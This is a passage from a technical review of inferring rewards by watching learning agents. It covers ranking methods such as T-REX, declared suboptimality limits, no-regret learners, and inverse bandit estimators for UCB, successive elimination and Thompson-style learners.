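If a learner switches directly from the uniform policy to leaving A and staying in B, both advantages, 0.125(1 + x) and 0.625 − 0.375x, must be positive, so x lies between −1 and 1.67. If the learner then keeps this policy, the upper limit falls to 1.5, the same limit an observer could infer from the final policy alone.

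Now suppose x = −5. Going to B then looks worthwhile only after the learner has learned to stay there, just as it does for a gradient learner with this reward. The learner therefore switches first to staying in both states, and then to leaving A. It reaches the same policy as a learner with x = 0, but takes one more switch.

| Policies observed | If each is only better than the last | If the learner switches greedily |
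|---|---|---|
| Uniform, then leave A and stay in B | x < 2 | −1 < x < 1.67 |
| Uniform, then stay in both, then leave A and stay in B | x < 1 | x < −1 |

A learner known only to improve could take either path with either reward, because every policy on both paths earns more than the one before. Only an observer who knows that the learner switches greedily can infer from the detour that leaving B is penalized.

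Greedy switching also leaves some rewards indistinguishable, however much data the observer has. If x is between 0 and 1.5, a greedy learner jumps to the final policy at its first switch, whatever policy it starts from. An observer therefore can't tell x = 0.1 from x = 1.4 by watching such learners, though a single exact gradient step would distinguish the two.

### Treating later behaviour as better behaviour

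*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, the ranking method that Ramponi and colleagues later compared with LOGEL. T-REX trains a neural network to assign a reward to each state, so that better trajectories get higher totals. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted totals for two trajectories, the model's probability that the second is better is exp(R₂)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Training maximizes the probability of the observed rankings. When a network gets every comparison right, doubling its rewards makes those rankings more probable, so the comparisons don't determine the reward's scale.

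Most of the experiments ranked trajectories by their true returns, but one used only the order in which a learner produced them. Brown and colleagues trained a PPO learner on three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, for 500 updates, saved its policy every five updates, and recorded one trajectory from each saved policy. At most stages of training, ranking the trajectories by time worked about as well as ranking them by true return. Occasional setbacks in the learner's progress may not matter much either, since the method tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs when they swapped trajectories in a correct ranking for Hopper.

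The observer had some help, however. Brown and colleagues used the true returns to choose which trajectories to include, such as the worst 9, 12 or 24 for HalfCheetah. They also added a standard effort penalty to the inferred reward when training the new policy.

Anything that changes steadily as the learner improves can also be mistaken for part of the reward. In the video game Pong, even with correctly ranked demonstrations, T-REX inferred a reward that favored long games without a clear winner, presumably because the player lost more slowly in the better demonstrations.

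An observer can even generate the comparisons itself. D-REX, the method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning*, copies a demonstrator's policy, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy, and assumes that noisier versions are worse. Brown and colleagues found that the resulting reward could train policies that significantly outperformed the demonstrator. Good results from a ranking method therefore do not show that the observer needed to see a real learner improve.

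### Demonstrators with a declared shortfall

Kim and colleagues replace comparisons with limits. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a number ε_k, and the observer assumes that the demonstrator's return is at most ε_k below the best possible. A reward r is compatible with the demonstrator if

max_d r·d − r·d_k ≤ ε_k,

where r·d is the return of a policy with occupancy measure d. The observer keeps only the rewards that are compatible with every demonstrator. An optimal demonstrator is the special case ε_k = 0.

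In the two-state world, the uniform policy earns 0.5 + 0.5x, which is 0.5 under the true reward, or 1 below the optimum. Suppose the observer knows that this shortfall is at most 1, and also sees the final policy and knows it is optimal. Then 1.5 − (0.5 + 0.5x) ≤ 1, so x is at least 0. If leaving B carried a large penalty, the uniform policy, which leaves half the time, would fall short by much more than 1. The final policy shows that x is at most 1.5.

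The observer gets this information from the declared limit and cannot get it by watching. With a looser limit of 3, x could be as low as −4. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had shown that adding suboptimal demonstrators to an optimal one can greatly reduce the ambiguity. Kim and colleagues study the case without an optimal demonstrator.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of compatible rewards. It does so exactly when at least one of them would make its shortfall larger than declared. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Let Z be the set of state-action pairs that the earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the fraction of time that the new one spends outside Z. If rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, the set shrinks whenever

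ε′ < α/|Z|,

where ε′ is the new demonstrator's limit and |Z| is the number of pairs in Z.

The proof uses a reward equal to 1/|Z| for every pair in Z and zero elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so their behavior does not rule it out. The new demonstrator spends time outside Z and therefore falls α/|Z| short of optimal. This is more than its limit allows, so its behavior does rule out the reward.

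This condition never applies to the later stages of a learner that starts with the uniform policy, because the learner already visits every pair it can reach and α is zero from then on. Its later policies can shrink the set only through the exact condition.

### Recovering the optimal policy from bad demonstrators

Suppose the observer sees only a demonstrator that stays put in both states. It earns 1 whatever x is, while the best possible return is the larger of 1.5 and x. If the observer knows that the shortfall is at most 0.5, x can be at most 1.5, the same bound an optimal demonstrator would have revealed. If the limit is 1 instead, x could be as high as 2, and at x = 2 leaving A and staying in B would fall 0.5 short of the optimum.

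The coverage theorem of Kim and colleagues generalises this. Let d* be the occupancy measure of the truly optimal policy, and let r̃ be any reward under which d* falls short by more than δ. The theorem requires a demonstrator k and a reward r′, with d* optimal under r′, that satisfy two conditions:

- Under r′, the shortfall of demonstrator k is within its limit ε_k, by no more than δ.
- Changing the reward from r′ to r̃ raises the return of d* by more than it raises the return of demonstrator k.

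The shortfall of demonstrator k under r̃ is then

[shortfall of d* under r̃] + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − d_k) + [shortfall of k under r′].

The first term is above δ, the second is positive and the third is at least ε_k − δ, so the total exceeds ε_k and the demonstrator rules out r̃. If the observer can find such a pair for every bad r̃, the optimal policy falls short by at most δ under every reward that isn't ruled out. None of the demonstrators has to be nearly optimal, but together they have to rule out every bad r̃, and their declared limits have to be almost exact.

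A separate theorem covers demonstrators that are close to optimal. It bounds the shortfall by the distance between d* and the nearest mixture of the demonstrators, plus the average declared limit for that mixture.

A constant reward satisfies every limit, so neither theorem excludes it. When comparisons are available, Kim and colleagues therefore add inequalities of the form r·(d_i − d_j) ≥ ε_ij, meaning that demonstrator i beats demonstrator j by at least ε_ij. This is the improvement inequality with a margin. The margins add up along a chain, so if a learner improves five times, by at least 0.02 each time, its best and worst possible policies must differ by at least 0.1.

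The demonstrators could be different people with different skills rather than stages of one learner. Without the added comparisons, their order doesn't affect the resulting set. To use the method on a single learner, someone would have to specify a limit for each stage.

### How rankings and likelihoods can fail

Kim and colleagues prove that two common alternatives can fail badly even when the demonstrators are informative. The maximum-entropy method treats each demonstrator as soft-optimal, with a temperature based on its declared limit, and selects the reward that makes all the behaviour most likely. Because it adds up the evidence from all the demonstrators, enough poor ones can outweigh a good one. For example, if one demonstrator nearly always takes the better of two options and enough others always take the worse, the method infers that the worse option is better.

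Their counterexample for ranking methods has three options. A good demonstrator always takes the first, two mediocre ones nearly always take the second, and a bad one always takes the third. The observer learns only that each of the other three demonstrators is better than the bad one. If rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, the T-REX formula gives the whole reward to the second option and none to the first, which is the best, because two of the three comparisons favour the second.

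The formula would correctly assign all the reward to the first option if the example included comparisons between the good demonstrator and the mediocre ones. The order of a learner's policies supplies these comparisons, but they aren't always enough. Suppose a learner takes the third option in ten recorded policies, the second in the next ten, and the first in only the last one. The observer then has 100 comparisons between the second and third options but only ten between the first and second. The formula again assigns all the reward to the second option, even though the learner's last improvement was from the second option to the first. The improvement inequalities would have ranked all three options correctly.

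This failure depends on the fixed total. If rewards could grow without limit, a reward function that satisfied every comparison would eventually fit better than one that violated some. T-REX places no such limit on its network during training, so the example is more a warning about combining rankings with a fixed scale than a prediction of how T-REX will behave.

### Experiments with declared shortfalls

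Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. In one case, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, a different one each time. The observer saw 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and assumed a shortfall of at most 0.1. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the inferred reward, so lower is better:

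| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case supports the coverage theorem, because the observer came close to the right answer without any good demonstrator. The first case looks more like one learner discovering portals over time, but it is weaker evidence about the value of watching that learner, because the last demonstrator was optimal and Kim and colleagues do not report how well an observer would have done with that demonstrator alone.

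The method also has to select one reward from the compatible set. It selects the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor baseline policy, so some of the method's advantage may come from this choice.

In a second experiment, a language model had to solve arithmetic problems by calling up to five tools in sequence. Each of five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the trained model preferred a correct answer to a slightly wrong one 75% of the time, up from 64% with one demonstrator. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

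### A learner whose regret vanishes

Instead of declared limits for each stage, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the learner is "no-regret" over the whole run. This means that its total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round goes to zero. The learner may get worse for a while, and the observer doesn't need to know how it updates.

They first consider a learner that chooses repeatedly among the same options, and prove that no observer can reliably infer the reward values. Suppose there are two options and the learner always takes the first. It has no regret if the rewards are 1 and 0, and none if both are 0.5. The observer sees the same actions in both cases, so whatever it guesses will be wrong by a fixed amount in at least one. The two cases also imply different noisy policies, so the observer can't reliably predict those either.

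This learner never tried the second option, so it seems to have been lucky. But a more sensible learner, which tries each option once and then sticks with the best, can reveal just as little. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its regret is at most the number of options. Yet its actions show only which option is best, so an observer could not tell whether the second option was worth 0.9 or 0.

The best action is much easier to find. The observer guesses that the learner's previous action has a reward of 1 and every other action a reward of 0. By acting on this guess, the observer copies the learner one round late. If the learner's regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the observer's total loss is at most 1 + f(T), where the extra 1 covers the first round.

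An observer who wants a single answer can choose the learner's most frequent action. Suppose the learner has five actions and a regret of at most 100 over 10,000 rounds. It must have taken its most frequent action at least 2,000 times, so that action can be at most 100/2,000 = 0.05 worse than the best.

For an environment with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest copying the learner's last action in each state, and say that the loss is at most f(T) plus the number of states. This bound can't hold when mistakes are irreversible. Suppose the first action leads permanently either to a state with a reward of 1 per round or to one with no reward. The learner may choose correctly, but the observer must make its first guess before seeing anything, and if it guesses wrong, its loss is almost T.

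### Why vanishing regret is more useful in auctions

Economists had already used the no-regret assumption to estimate what advertisers think a click is worth. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (2015) finds every pair of a value v and an average regret ε that is consistent with a bidder's behaviour. For each alternative bid, the observer calculates how many more auctions the bidder would have won on average, Δx, and how much more it would have paid, Δp. The bidder's regret is at most ε only if

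v · Δx − Δp ≤ ε

for every alternative. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses the same kind of inequalities and treats the regret as unknown too, because an analyst who believes that bidders have low regret rarely knows how low.

Suppose a higher bid would have won 10 percentage points more of the auctions and cost 0.04 more on average, while a lower bid would have won 10 points fewer and saved 0.03. If the bidder has no regret, its value is between 0.3 and 0.4. If its average regret is 0.01, the range widens to between 0.2 and 0.5.

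The observer can get a range here because it knows much more about the reward than in the two-option example. Prices are in known units, only the value is unknown, and the other bidders' behaviour shows what different bids would have achieved.

### An observer who can intervene

The difficulty remains even when the observer can interact with the learner. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) study an observer who plays a repeated game against a no-regret learner and wants to exploit it. They show that even if the learner has only two possible payoff tables, for any strategy the observer chooses, some no-regret learner will prevent the observer from succeeding in both cases.

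The problem becomes solvable if the learner has two actions and each of its updates improves its payoff against the observer's last move. The direction of the update then shows which action is better against that move. The observer can choose its moves to halve the range of possible answers with each update, so ten updates narrow it about a thousandfold. A passive observer gets the same kind of comparison from each update but can't choose which one.

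Payments can reveal the differences in reward between actions even for an arbitrary no-regret learner. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the observer offers a payment for each action and adjusts the payments to keep the learner's total reward as low as possible. Over time, the average payments cancel the differences, so the observer can infer them from the payments but can't determine the overall level of the rewards. Simply raising a payment until the learner switches actions would not reveal the differences, because the learner also responds to past payments.

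*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) reduces the number of rounds needed for a single learner with M actions from the order of M³/ε² to M/ε², where ε is the allowed error. For ten actions, this is a hundredfold reduction, ignoring constants.

### A learner that settles into noisy choices

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a stronger result for passive observers by assuming that the learner never stops trying inferior actions. In round t, the learner has an estimate R̂_t of the reward and takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βR̂_t(a)), where β is the inverse temperature. The estimate converges to the true reward R* fast enough that its errors over t rounds sum to at most f(t), which grows more slowly than t.

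The observer simply counts actions. If p_t(a) is the fraction of earlier rounds in which the learner took action a, the estimate is

R_t(a) = (1/β) · [log p_t(a) − average of log p_t over all actions] + σ/|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. The observer has to know β, which fixes the scale, and σ, the total of all the rewards, which fixes the level. For example, suppose β = 1 and two rewards add up to 1. If the learner takes the first option in 72% of rounds, the observer infers rewards of 0.97 and 0.03. The exact percentage for rewards of 1 and 0 would be 73.1%.

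Let κ_t be the smallest probability that either p_t or the converged policy gives to any action. Once the learner has tried every action, the largest error in the estimated rewards is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(1/κ_t) · [(2/β) · √(2 log(2|A|(T − 1)/δ)/(t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(t − 1)].

The first term in the brackets is sampling error, and the second comes from the learner's mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that if f(t) grows like √t, the total error over T rounds also grows like √T, apart from a logarithmic factor.

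This treats κ_t as a constant, but it can be tiny. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, κ_t is about 0.27. After 10,000 rounds, with δ = 0.05 and f(t) = √t, the bound is about 0.42, although the typical sampling error is closer to 0.01. With β = 10, the converged learner takes the worse option about once in 22,000 rounds. The guarantee might not apply until about that many rounds have passed, and even then it would be very weak.

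With several states, the observer counts actions separately in each state and estimates the optimal action values instead of the rewards. It must know the sum of the action values in each state, an assumption that removes the shaping ambiguity in advance.

### What remains conjecture

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some observer can also predict the learner's eventual noisy policy well. They measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies implied by the observer's estimate and by the true reward. For repeated choices, they conjecture that the total divergence is at most of order β√(|A|T). For several states, they expect β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions.

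Part of the first conjecture follows from their error bound. If every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the divergence is at most 2βe, and acting on the estimate loses at most 2e. Counting actions therefore gives roughly √T growth for both measures, once the learner has tried every action. There is still no bound without the factor 1/κ_t, and the conjecture would supply one.

They also prove that a small total divergence would guarantee good decisions, but their argument supports only a weaker bound than the one stated. It bounds the loss in each round by a multiple of the square root of the divergence, so a total divergence of order √T guarantees a total loss of order T^(3/4), rather than the stated √T.

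### An estimator that ignores the order

The counting estimator depends only on the totals of the learner's past actions, not their order, so it gives the same answer for a learner that got steadily better, one that got steadily worse, or one that never changed, as long as the totals match. Its guarantee comes from the assumption that the learner converges. The error bound is smallest for a learner that knows the true reward from the start, because f is then zero.

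Early behaviour is therefore a source of error for this observer. In the two-state world, a Boltzmann-rational learner at temperature 1 eventually stays in B with probability 0.818. The log-odds of staying equal 1.5 − x, so the observer infers x = 0. If the learner instead chose at random for the first half of its visits to B, its overall frequency of staying would be 0.659, and the observer would infer x = 0.84. The observer would get a better estimate by discarding the first half of the data.

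An observer who knew how the learner explores could use the timing of its choices to learn about its reward. Knowing only that the learner converges is not enough to interpret that timing.

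## A learner that explores options with unknown payoffs

In a multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses among the same options, called arms, without knowing their reward distributions in advance. Each choice, or pull, gives a random reward from the chosen arm's distribution, which never changes, and the learner sees only that reward. The learner therefore has to divide its pulls between the arm that looks best so far and arms it knows too little about. There is only one state, so a choice affects later ones only through what the learner finds out.

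The observer sees only which arms the learner pulls. Suppose one arm pays 0.75 on average and the other pays x, whose true value is 0.25. A learner that has converged pulls the first arm every time, which shows only that x is below 0.75. But a learner that starts without knowing the payoffs has to try the second arm, and it will usually give up sooner if that arm is much worse, so the number of times it pulls the second arm is evidence of how far x is below 0.75.

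*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) poses the task of inferring rewards from such a learner's choices and calls it the inverse bandit problem. The paper mainly studies a robot that helps a person who is still learning what they like, but it also tests an observer that only watches. In that test, each of four arms gave a reward of 1 or 0 with an unknown probability, and the observer saw five choices by one of five kinds of learner. When the observer knew how the learner learned, seeing the choices made the true probabilities more plausible for all five kinds, though only barely for two. When it instead assumed that the learner already knew the best arm and occasionally chose another by mistake, seeing the choices made the true probabilities less plausible for three of the five.

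### How much any observer could know

Guo and colleagues proved error bounds for the inverse bandit problem. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the observer knows the best arm's mean reward, here 0.75, but not which arm has it. An arm's gap is how far its mean reward falls below the best arm's.

Their first result is a lower bound. If n is the expected number of times the learner pulls an inferior arm, the observer's expected error in that arm's mean is at least

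(1/16) · min(1/√n, 1).

More exactly, the error must be this large for at least one of two bandits, the actual one and another that differs only in the mean of that arm. The bound couldn't hold for one bandit alone, because an observer who always guesses 0.25 makes no error when x is 0.25. Guo and colleagues prove the bound for arms that pay 1 or 0, with means between 0.25 and 0.75.

The proof shifts the arm's mean by ε. If the observer can't tell the two bandits apart, its error is at least ε/2 in one of them. The learner's whole experience changes the probability of any event by at most ε√(8n/3) between the two bandits, so the error is at least

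(ε/2) · (1 − ε√(8n/3)).

An ε of about 0.31/√n maximizes this and gives the bound. The learner's experience includes its rewards, so the bound also holds for an observer who sees them. It limits what anyone, including the learner, can learn from n noisy rewards.

This sets the observer's interests against the learner's. Each pull of an inferior arm adds its gap to the regret, so a learner with little regret has rarely pulled them. The most efficient learners pull an inferior arm a number of times that grows only like log T, where T is the number of rounds. The lower bound then shrinks like 1/√(log T). Halving it requires raising T to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 rounds to a trillion.

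### Exploring on a fixed schedule

A learner may explore a great deal and still reveal almost nothing about its reward. Guo and colleagues give the example of an explore-then-commit learner, which pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then sticks with whichever did best. With T = 1,000,000, it explores for 10,000 rounds and pulls each of our two arms about 5,000 times. An observer who saw the rewards could estimate x to within about 0.006, but one who sees only the pulls learns just which arm did best. That would almost always be the first arm, whether x were 0.25 or 0.70.

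To infer the reward, the observer needs a learner whose exploration depends on the size of the gaps between the options' payoffs. The impossibility result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that vanishing regret alone is not enough.

### When the learner gives up on an arm

Two standard learners explore in this way. Both keep track of each arm's average reward and a margin of error around it,

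C(n) = √(2 log T / n),

which shrinks as the number of pulls n grows.

Successive elimination pulls all the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm for good once its average is at least 2C(n) below the highest average. When it drops an arm, the difference has only just reached 2C(n), because otherwise it would have dropped the arm earlier. The observer knows n and T, so it can calculate 2C(n) and take that as the gap. If T is 10,000 and the learner drops the second arm after 295 pulls, the observer infers a gap of 2√(18.42/295) = 0.50, so x = 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25.

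An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner always pulls the arm whose average plus margin is highest. It never drops an arm, so the observer looks at its last pull of the second arm before it returned to the first. The second arm had the higher sum at that pull, and the first arm had the higher sum when it was next pulled. The two sums must have been nearly equal, so the difference between the averages was close to the difference between the margins. If the learner had pulled the second arm 62 times and the first 9,900 times by then, the margins were 0.545 and 0.043, and the observer again infers a gap of 0.50.

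Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error for both learners is at most a constant times

√(log(n√K)/n),

where K is the number of arms. T must be large enough that the learner will almost certainly pull the best arm most often. Apart from the constant and the logarithm, this matches the lower bound, so the observer does nearly as well from the pulls alone as it would if it saw every reward.

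The proof splits the error into two parts. The smaller part is the difference between the observer's estimate and the gap between the learner's own averages, and it shrinks quickly, roughly like 1/n. The larger part is the error in those averages, which comes from chance in the learner's draws. In effect, the observer recovers the learner's estimate of the arm at the time the learner stopped choosing it.

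A learner that explores more therefore gives the observer better estimates. Guo and colleagues vary the amount of exploration by replacing log T in the margin with (T^b − 1)/b, where b is between 0 and 1. Regret then grows like T^b, and letting b go to zero gives back log T. With T = 10,000 and b = 0.25, the new quantity is 36, compared with 9.2 for log T. The table gives rough figures for the two-arm example, on the assumption that the learner's averages are close to the true means when it gives up:

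| Learner | Pulls of the second arm | Typical error in x | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, standard margin | 62 | 0.055 | 31 |
| UCB, b = 0.25 | 210 | 0.030 | 105 |
| Successive elimination, standard margin | 295 | 0.036 | 147 |
| Successive elimination, b = 0.25 | 1,152 | 0.018 | 576 |

Running the learner for longer helps much less. If the standard UCB learner ran for 100 million rounds instead of 10,000, the typical error would fall only from 0.055 to 0.036.

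Very bad arms are harder to estimate than slightly bad ones because the learner stops pulling them sooner. The number of times it pulls an arm is roughly proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between that arm's average payoff and the best arm's. The typical error is therefore proportional to the gap, so the observer can estimate every gap with about the same percentage error.

### What the observer has to know about the learner

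These estimates depend on the exact formula for the margin. An observer that knows only that the number of pulls of an inferior arm, n, is some multiple of log T/gap² could estimate the gap as c√(log T/n), but it would have to guess c. If the learner pulled an arm 295 times in 10,000 rounds, the gap is 0.50 for successive elimination but about 0.21 for UCB. If the observer guesses the wrong c, its estimate will be off by the same factor however long it watches, which is why Guo and colleagues call this estimate inconsistent. The observer can still rank the arms by their pull counts.

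Guo and colleagues say the simple estimate fails because it ignores the round-by-round structure of the learner's choices. That is true for UCB, where the observer also needs to know how many times the learner had pulled the best arm when it last tried the other one. But for successive elimination, the correct estimate uses only the pull count, with c = 2√2, so the simple estimate fails there only because its constant is wrong.

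Multiplying the rewards and the margins by the same number leaves every pull unchanged, so an observer who knows the form of the margin but not its size gets every gap wrong by the same factor. The observer can still tell when one arm is twice as far behind the best arm as another. The size of the margin sets the scale of the inferred rewards, as the temperature does for a soft policy improver.

Both learners only compare arms, so an observer who didn't already know the best arm's mean reward could recover the gaps between the arms' means but not the means themselves.

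Chan and colleagues study a learner that responds to a constant added to every reward, although Guo and colleagues say that any natural learner ignores such a constant. When every pull gives a reward of 1 or 0, this "win-stay-lose-shift" learner repeats its choice after a 1 and switches to a random other arm after a 0. Each choice therefore reveals the previous reward, and an observer can estimate every arm's absolute mean reward as well as if it had seen the rewards directly. The learner does badly because it never stops switching.

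### Tests on simulated and semi-synthetic data

Guo and colleagues simulated two arms with means of 1 and 0.5 and normally distributed noise, over 500 to 5,000 rounds. The UCB learner with b = 0.25 had more regret than the one with b = 0.15, and the observer estimated its rewards more accurately. When they plotted the squared error against regret, the results for both learners fell on the same line, with the error inversely proportional to regret, as the theory predicts. With four arms, the estimates were worst for the arms with the largest gaps. Successive elimination gave similar results.

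They then built bandit problems from two scientific data sets. The first contains 224 ways of fast-charging a battery, where the reward is how many cycles the battery lasts. A laboratory looking for the best method might test the promising ones repeatedly, as a UCB learner would. The observer tries to infer the battery lifetime under every method from the order of the tests. With 20 methods, the estimates improved as the search went on. One method gave similar lifetimes at low and high temperatures, but the observer estimated its lifetime more accurately at low temperatures. All the methods perform about equally well there, so the learner takes longer to reject any of them.

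The second data set measures how strongly each of about 13,000 fruit-fly genes affects influenza virus replication. Guo and colleagues drew bandits of 100, 200 and 400 genes and tracked one gene that was in all three. The error for that gene hardly depended on the number of genes in the bandit.

In both cases the learner was simulated, and the observer knew its update rule and settings. Some of the battery runs lasted between 25,000 and 70,000 rounds, far more tests than a laboratory would be likely to run. The experiments show that the estimators work when their assumptions hold and the differences between the arms are realistic. They do not test whether an observer could identify the rule that a person or a laboratory follows.

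With thousands of arms, a learner can't try each one many times. In *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Guha, James and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to arms whose rewards depend linearly on shared features, so the learner learns about other arms from each pull. Their learner eliminates arms in phases. They prove a lower bound for any observer, and test their method on simulated data and on a demonstration using MovieLens film ratings.

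### Recovering what the learner believes

The estimators for UCB and successive elimination assume the learner follows a fixed rule without randomness. Guo and colleagues leave randomised learners as an open problem, and note that people are known to randomise. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study randomised learners with a different goal, which is to recover what the learner currently believes about the gaps, whether or not those beliefs are true.

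A learner's beliefs about the payoffs can easily differ from the true payoffs. Suppose two arms have means that differ by 0.3, with a noise variance of 1, and the learner has pulled each arm ten times. If it started with the same expectations of both, there is about a one in four chance that it now believes the worse arm is better. An observer who recovers the learner's beliefs perfectly will then recover the same wrong ranking.

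Beliefs are the better target for predicting what the learner will do next. Petriconi and colleagues also argue that, without further information, they are the only reward-related quantity that an observer can learn from a learner's actions. Guo and colleagues do estimate the true means, but only by treating the learner's averages as close to them, and the lower bound limits how close those averages can be. Estimating beliefs avoids that bound because beliefs are a different quantity from the true rewards, so it doesn't tell the observer any more about the true rewards.

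### Inverting the choice probabilities

In the model of Petriconi and colleagues, the learner's belief about each arm is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The mean depends on rewards that the observer can't see, but σ depends only on the learner's initial uncertainty, the noise variance and the number of pulls. If the initial variance and the noise variance are both 1 and the arms are unrelated, an arm's σ is 1/√(1 + n) after n pulls. An observer who knows the two variances can therefore calculate σ at every round.

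A popular way to choose with such beliefs is Thompson sampling. The learner draws a random value from its belief about each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw, so it chooses each arm with the probability that it currently thinks the arm is best. With many arms, this probability has no simple formula that an observer could invert. Petriconi and colleagues replace it with an approximation called LITE, which gives arm a the probability

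q_a = v((μ_a − κ)/σ_a).

Here v is a function that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution Φ, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Applying the inverse of v gives

μ_a = σ_a · v⁻¹(q_a) + κ.

The observer doesn't know κ, but it is the same for every arm and cancels in a comparison. The believed gap between arms b and a is

μ_b − μ_a = σ_b · v⁻¹(q_b) − σ_a · v⁻¹(q_a).

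If the observer knows the probabilities exactly, this recovers every believed gap exactly in every round. The κ that cancels is the familiar unknown constant. The scale of the inferred gaps comes from σ, so an observer who assumed uncertainties twice as large would infer gaps twice as large.

For two arms with σ = 1 and the normal distribution for v, the formula reduces to 2Φ⁻¹(q), where q is the probability of the preferred arm, because the two probabilities add up to 1. If the learner chooses the arms with probabilities 0.84 and 0.16, its estimated gap between them is 1.99. With σ = 0.1 for both arms, as after 99 pulls of each, the same probabilities would mean an estimated gap of only 0.199.

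The normal rule only approximates Thompson sampling, even with two arms. The LITE probability of the preferred arm is Φ(gap/(σ_a + σ_b)), while a Thompson sampler chooses it with probability Φ(gap/√(σ_a² + σ_b²)). If σ = 1 for both arms, a Thompson sampler that chooses with probabilities 0.84 and 0.16 has an estimated gap of 1.41. An observer using the LITE formula would infer 1.99, which is 41% too high. The discrepancy shrinks as one arm becomes much better known than the other. With two arms, the observer could invert the Thompson formula instead, so the approximation is useful mainly when there are more.

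### Stability and coverage

In practice the observer has to estimate the choice probabilities, and the effect of an error depends on how decided the learner is. The table shows the two-arm example with σ = 1:

| Choice probabilities | Believed gap | Change in the gap if the observer's estimate of the higher probability is 0.005 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 and 0.16 | 1.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4.65 | 0.50 |

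The slope of v⁻¹ grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Once the learner has nearly settled on one arm, very different beliefs about the other produce almost the same behaviour. (An observer who counts choices does somewhat better than the table suggests, because the same number of observations gives a smaller error in a probability of 0.99 than in one of 0.84.)

Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only "relevant" rounds. They call the arm that the learner pulls most often the reference arm. A round is relevant if the learner pulls a different arm and assigns both arms a probability of at least m, a chosen threshold. Coverage is the fraction of rounds that are relevant. Raising m makes the inversion more stable but reduces coverage. Coverage also falls as the learner converges. For example, m = 0.2 would exclude a round with probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16.

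The measure of success is the sum of the errors in the relevant rounds divided by the total number of rounds T. This equals the average error in a relevant round times the coverage, which is the fraction of rounds that are relevant. The measure can therefore be small because the estimates are good or because few rounds are relevant. For example, if the average error in a relevant round is 0.3 and 1% of rounds are relevant, the measure is 0.003.

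### The error bounds

Suppose every estimated probability is within η of the true one. In a relevant round, the error in the believed gap is at most

(σ_a + σ_b) · c · η,

where a is the arm that the learner pulled, b is the reference arm, and c is the steepest slope of v⁻¹ over the range of probabilities that the errors allow. The uncertainties shrink as the learner gains experience, so the same error in a probability matters less later on. Adding up the rounds gives a bound on the coverage-weighted error:

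c · η · [((√2 · s + 1) · √G + 2s)/√T + (N + 1)/T].

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, and N is the number of pulls of arms other than the reference arm. G is the most that T observations could reveal about the arms' means, and it grows like log T. The bound requires initial variances of at most 1 and a threshold m greater than 2η. For a no-regret learner with a unique best arm, N/T goes to zero, and so does the bound.

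The guarantee is weak for runs of moderate length. For example, suppose a learner with four unrelated arms spends 30% of 2,000 rounds away from the reference arm. With noise and initial variances of 1, η = 0.05 and m = 0.2, the bound under the normal rule is about 0.15. If a tenth of all rounds are relevant, this allows an average error of 1.5 in each recovered gap, which is more than the largest true gap of 1 in the simulations that Petriconi and colleagues ran.

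The bound also leaves open where the probability estimates come from, since one action can't reveal the distribution behind it. Petriconi and colleagues analyse a learner that updates its beliefs only after each batch of n choices, so that the observer can count how often it chose each arm in the batch. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is then within

η = √(log(2KB/δ)/(2n)),

where B is the number of batches. For four arms and 20,000 rounds, with δ = 0.05, η is 0.094 for batches of 500 and 0.043 for batches of 2,000. Because m must exceed 2η, the smaller batches need a threshold of at least 0.19. Larger batches also delay the learner's updates, which adds a factor of √n to the main term of the bound and cancels the gain from the smaller η. They help mostly by keeping the probabilities away from the steep part of v⁻¹.

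A final theorem covers learners that only resemble the LITE rule. If the learner's choice probabilities differ from the rule's by at most ε, ε replaces η in the first bound. If its believed gaps differ from those of the reference model, the largest difference is added to the bound. A Thompson sampler with normal beliefs has the same gaps as the model, so only its choice probabilities differ. In the two-arm example with equal uncertainties, these probabilities differ by up to 0.083, so the theorem would apply only with a threshold above 0.166.

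### Simulations of belief recovery

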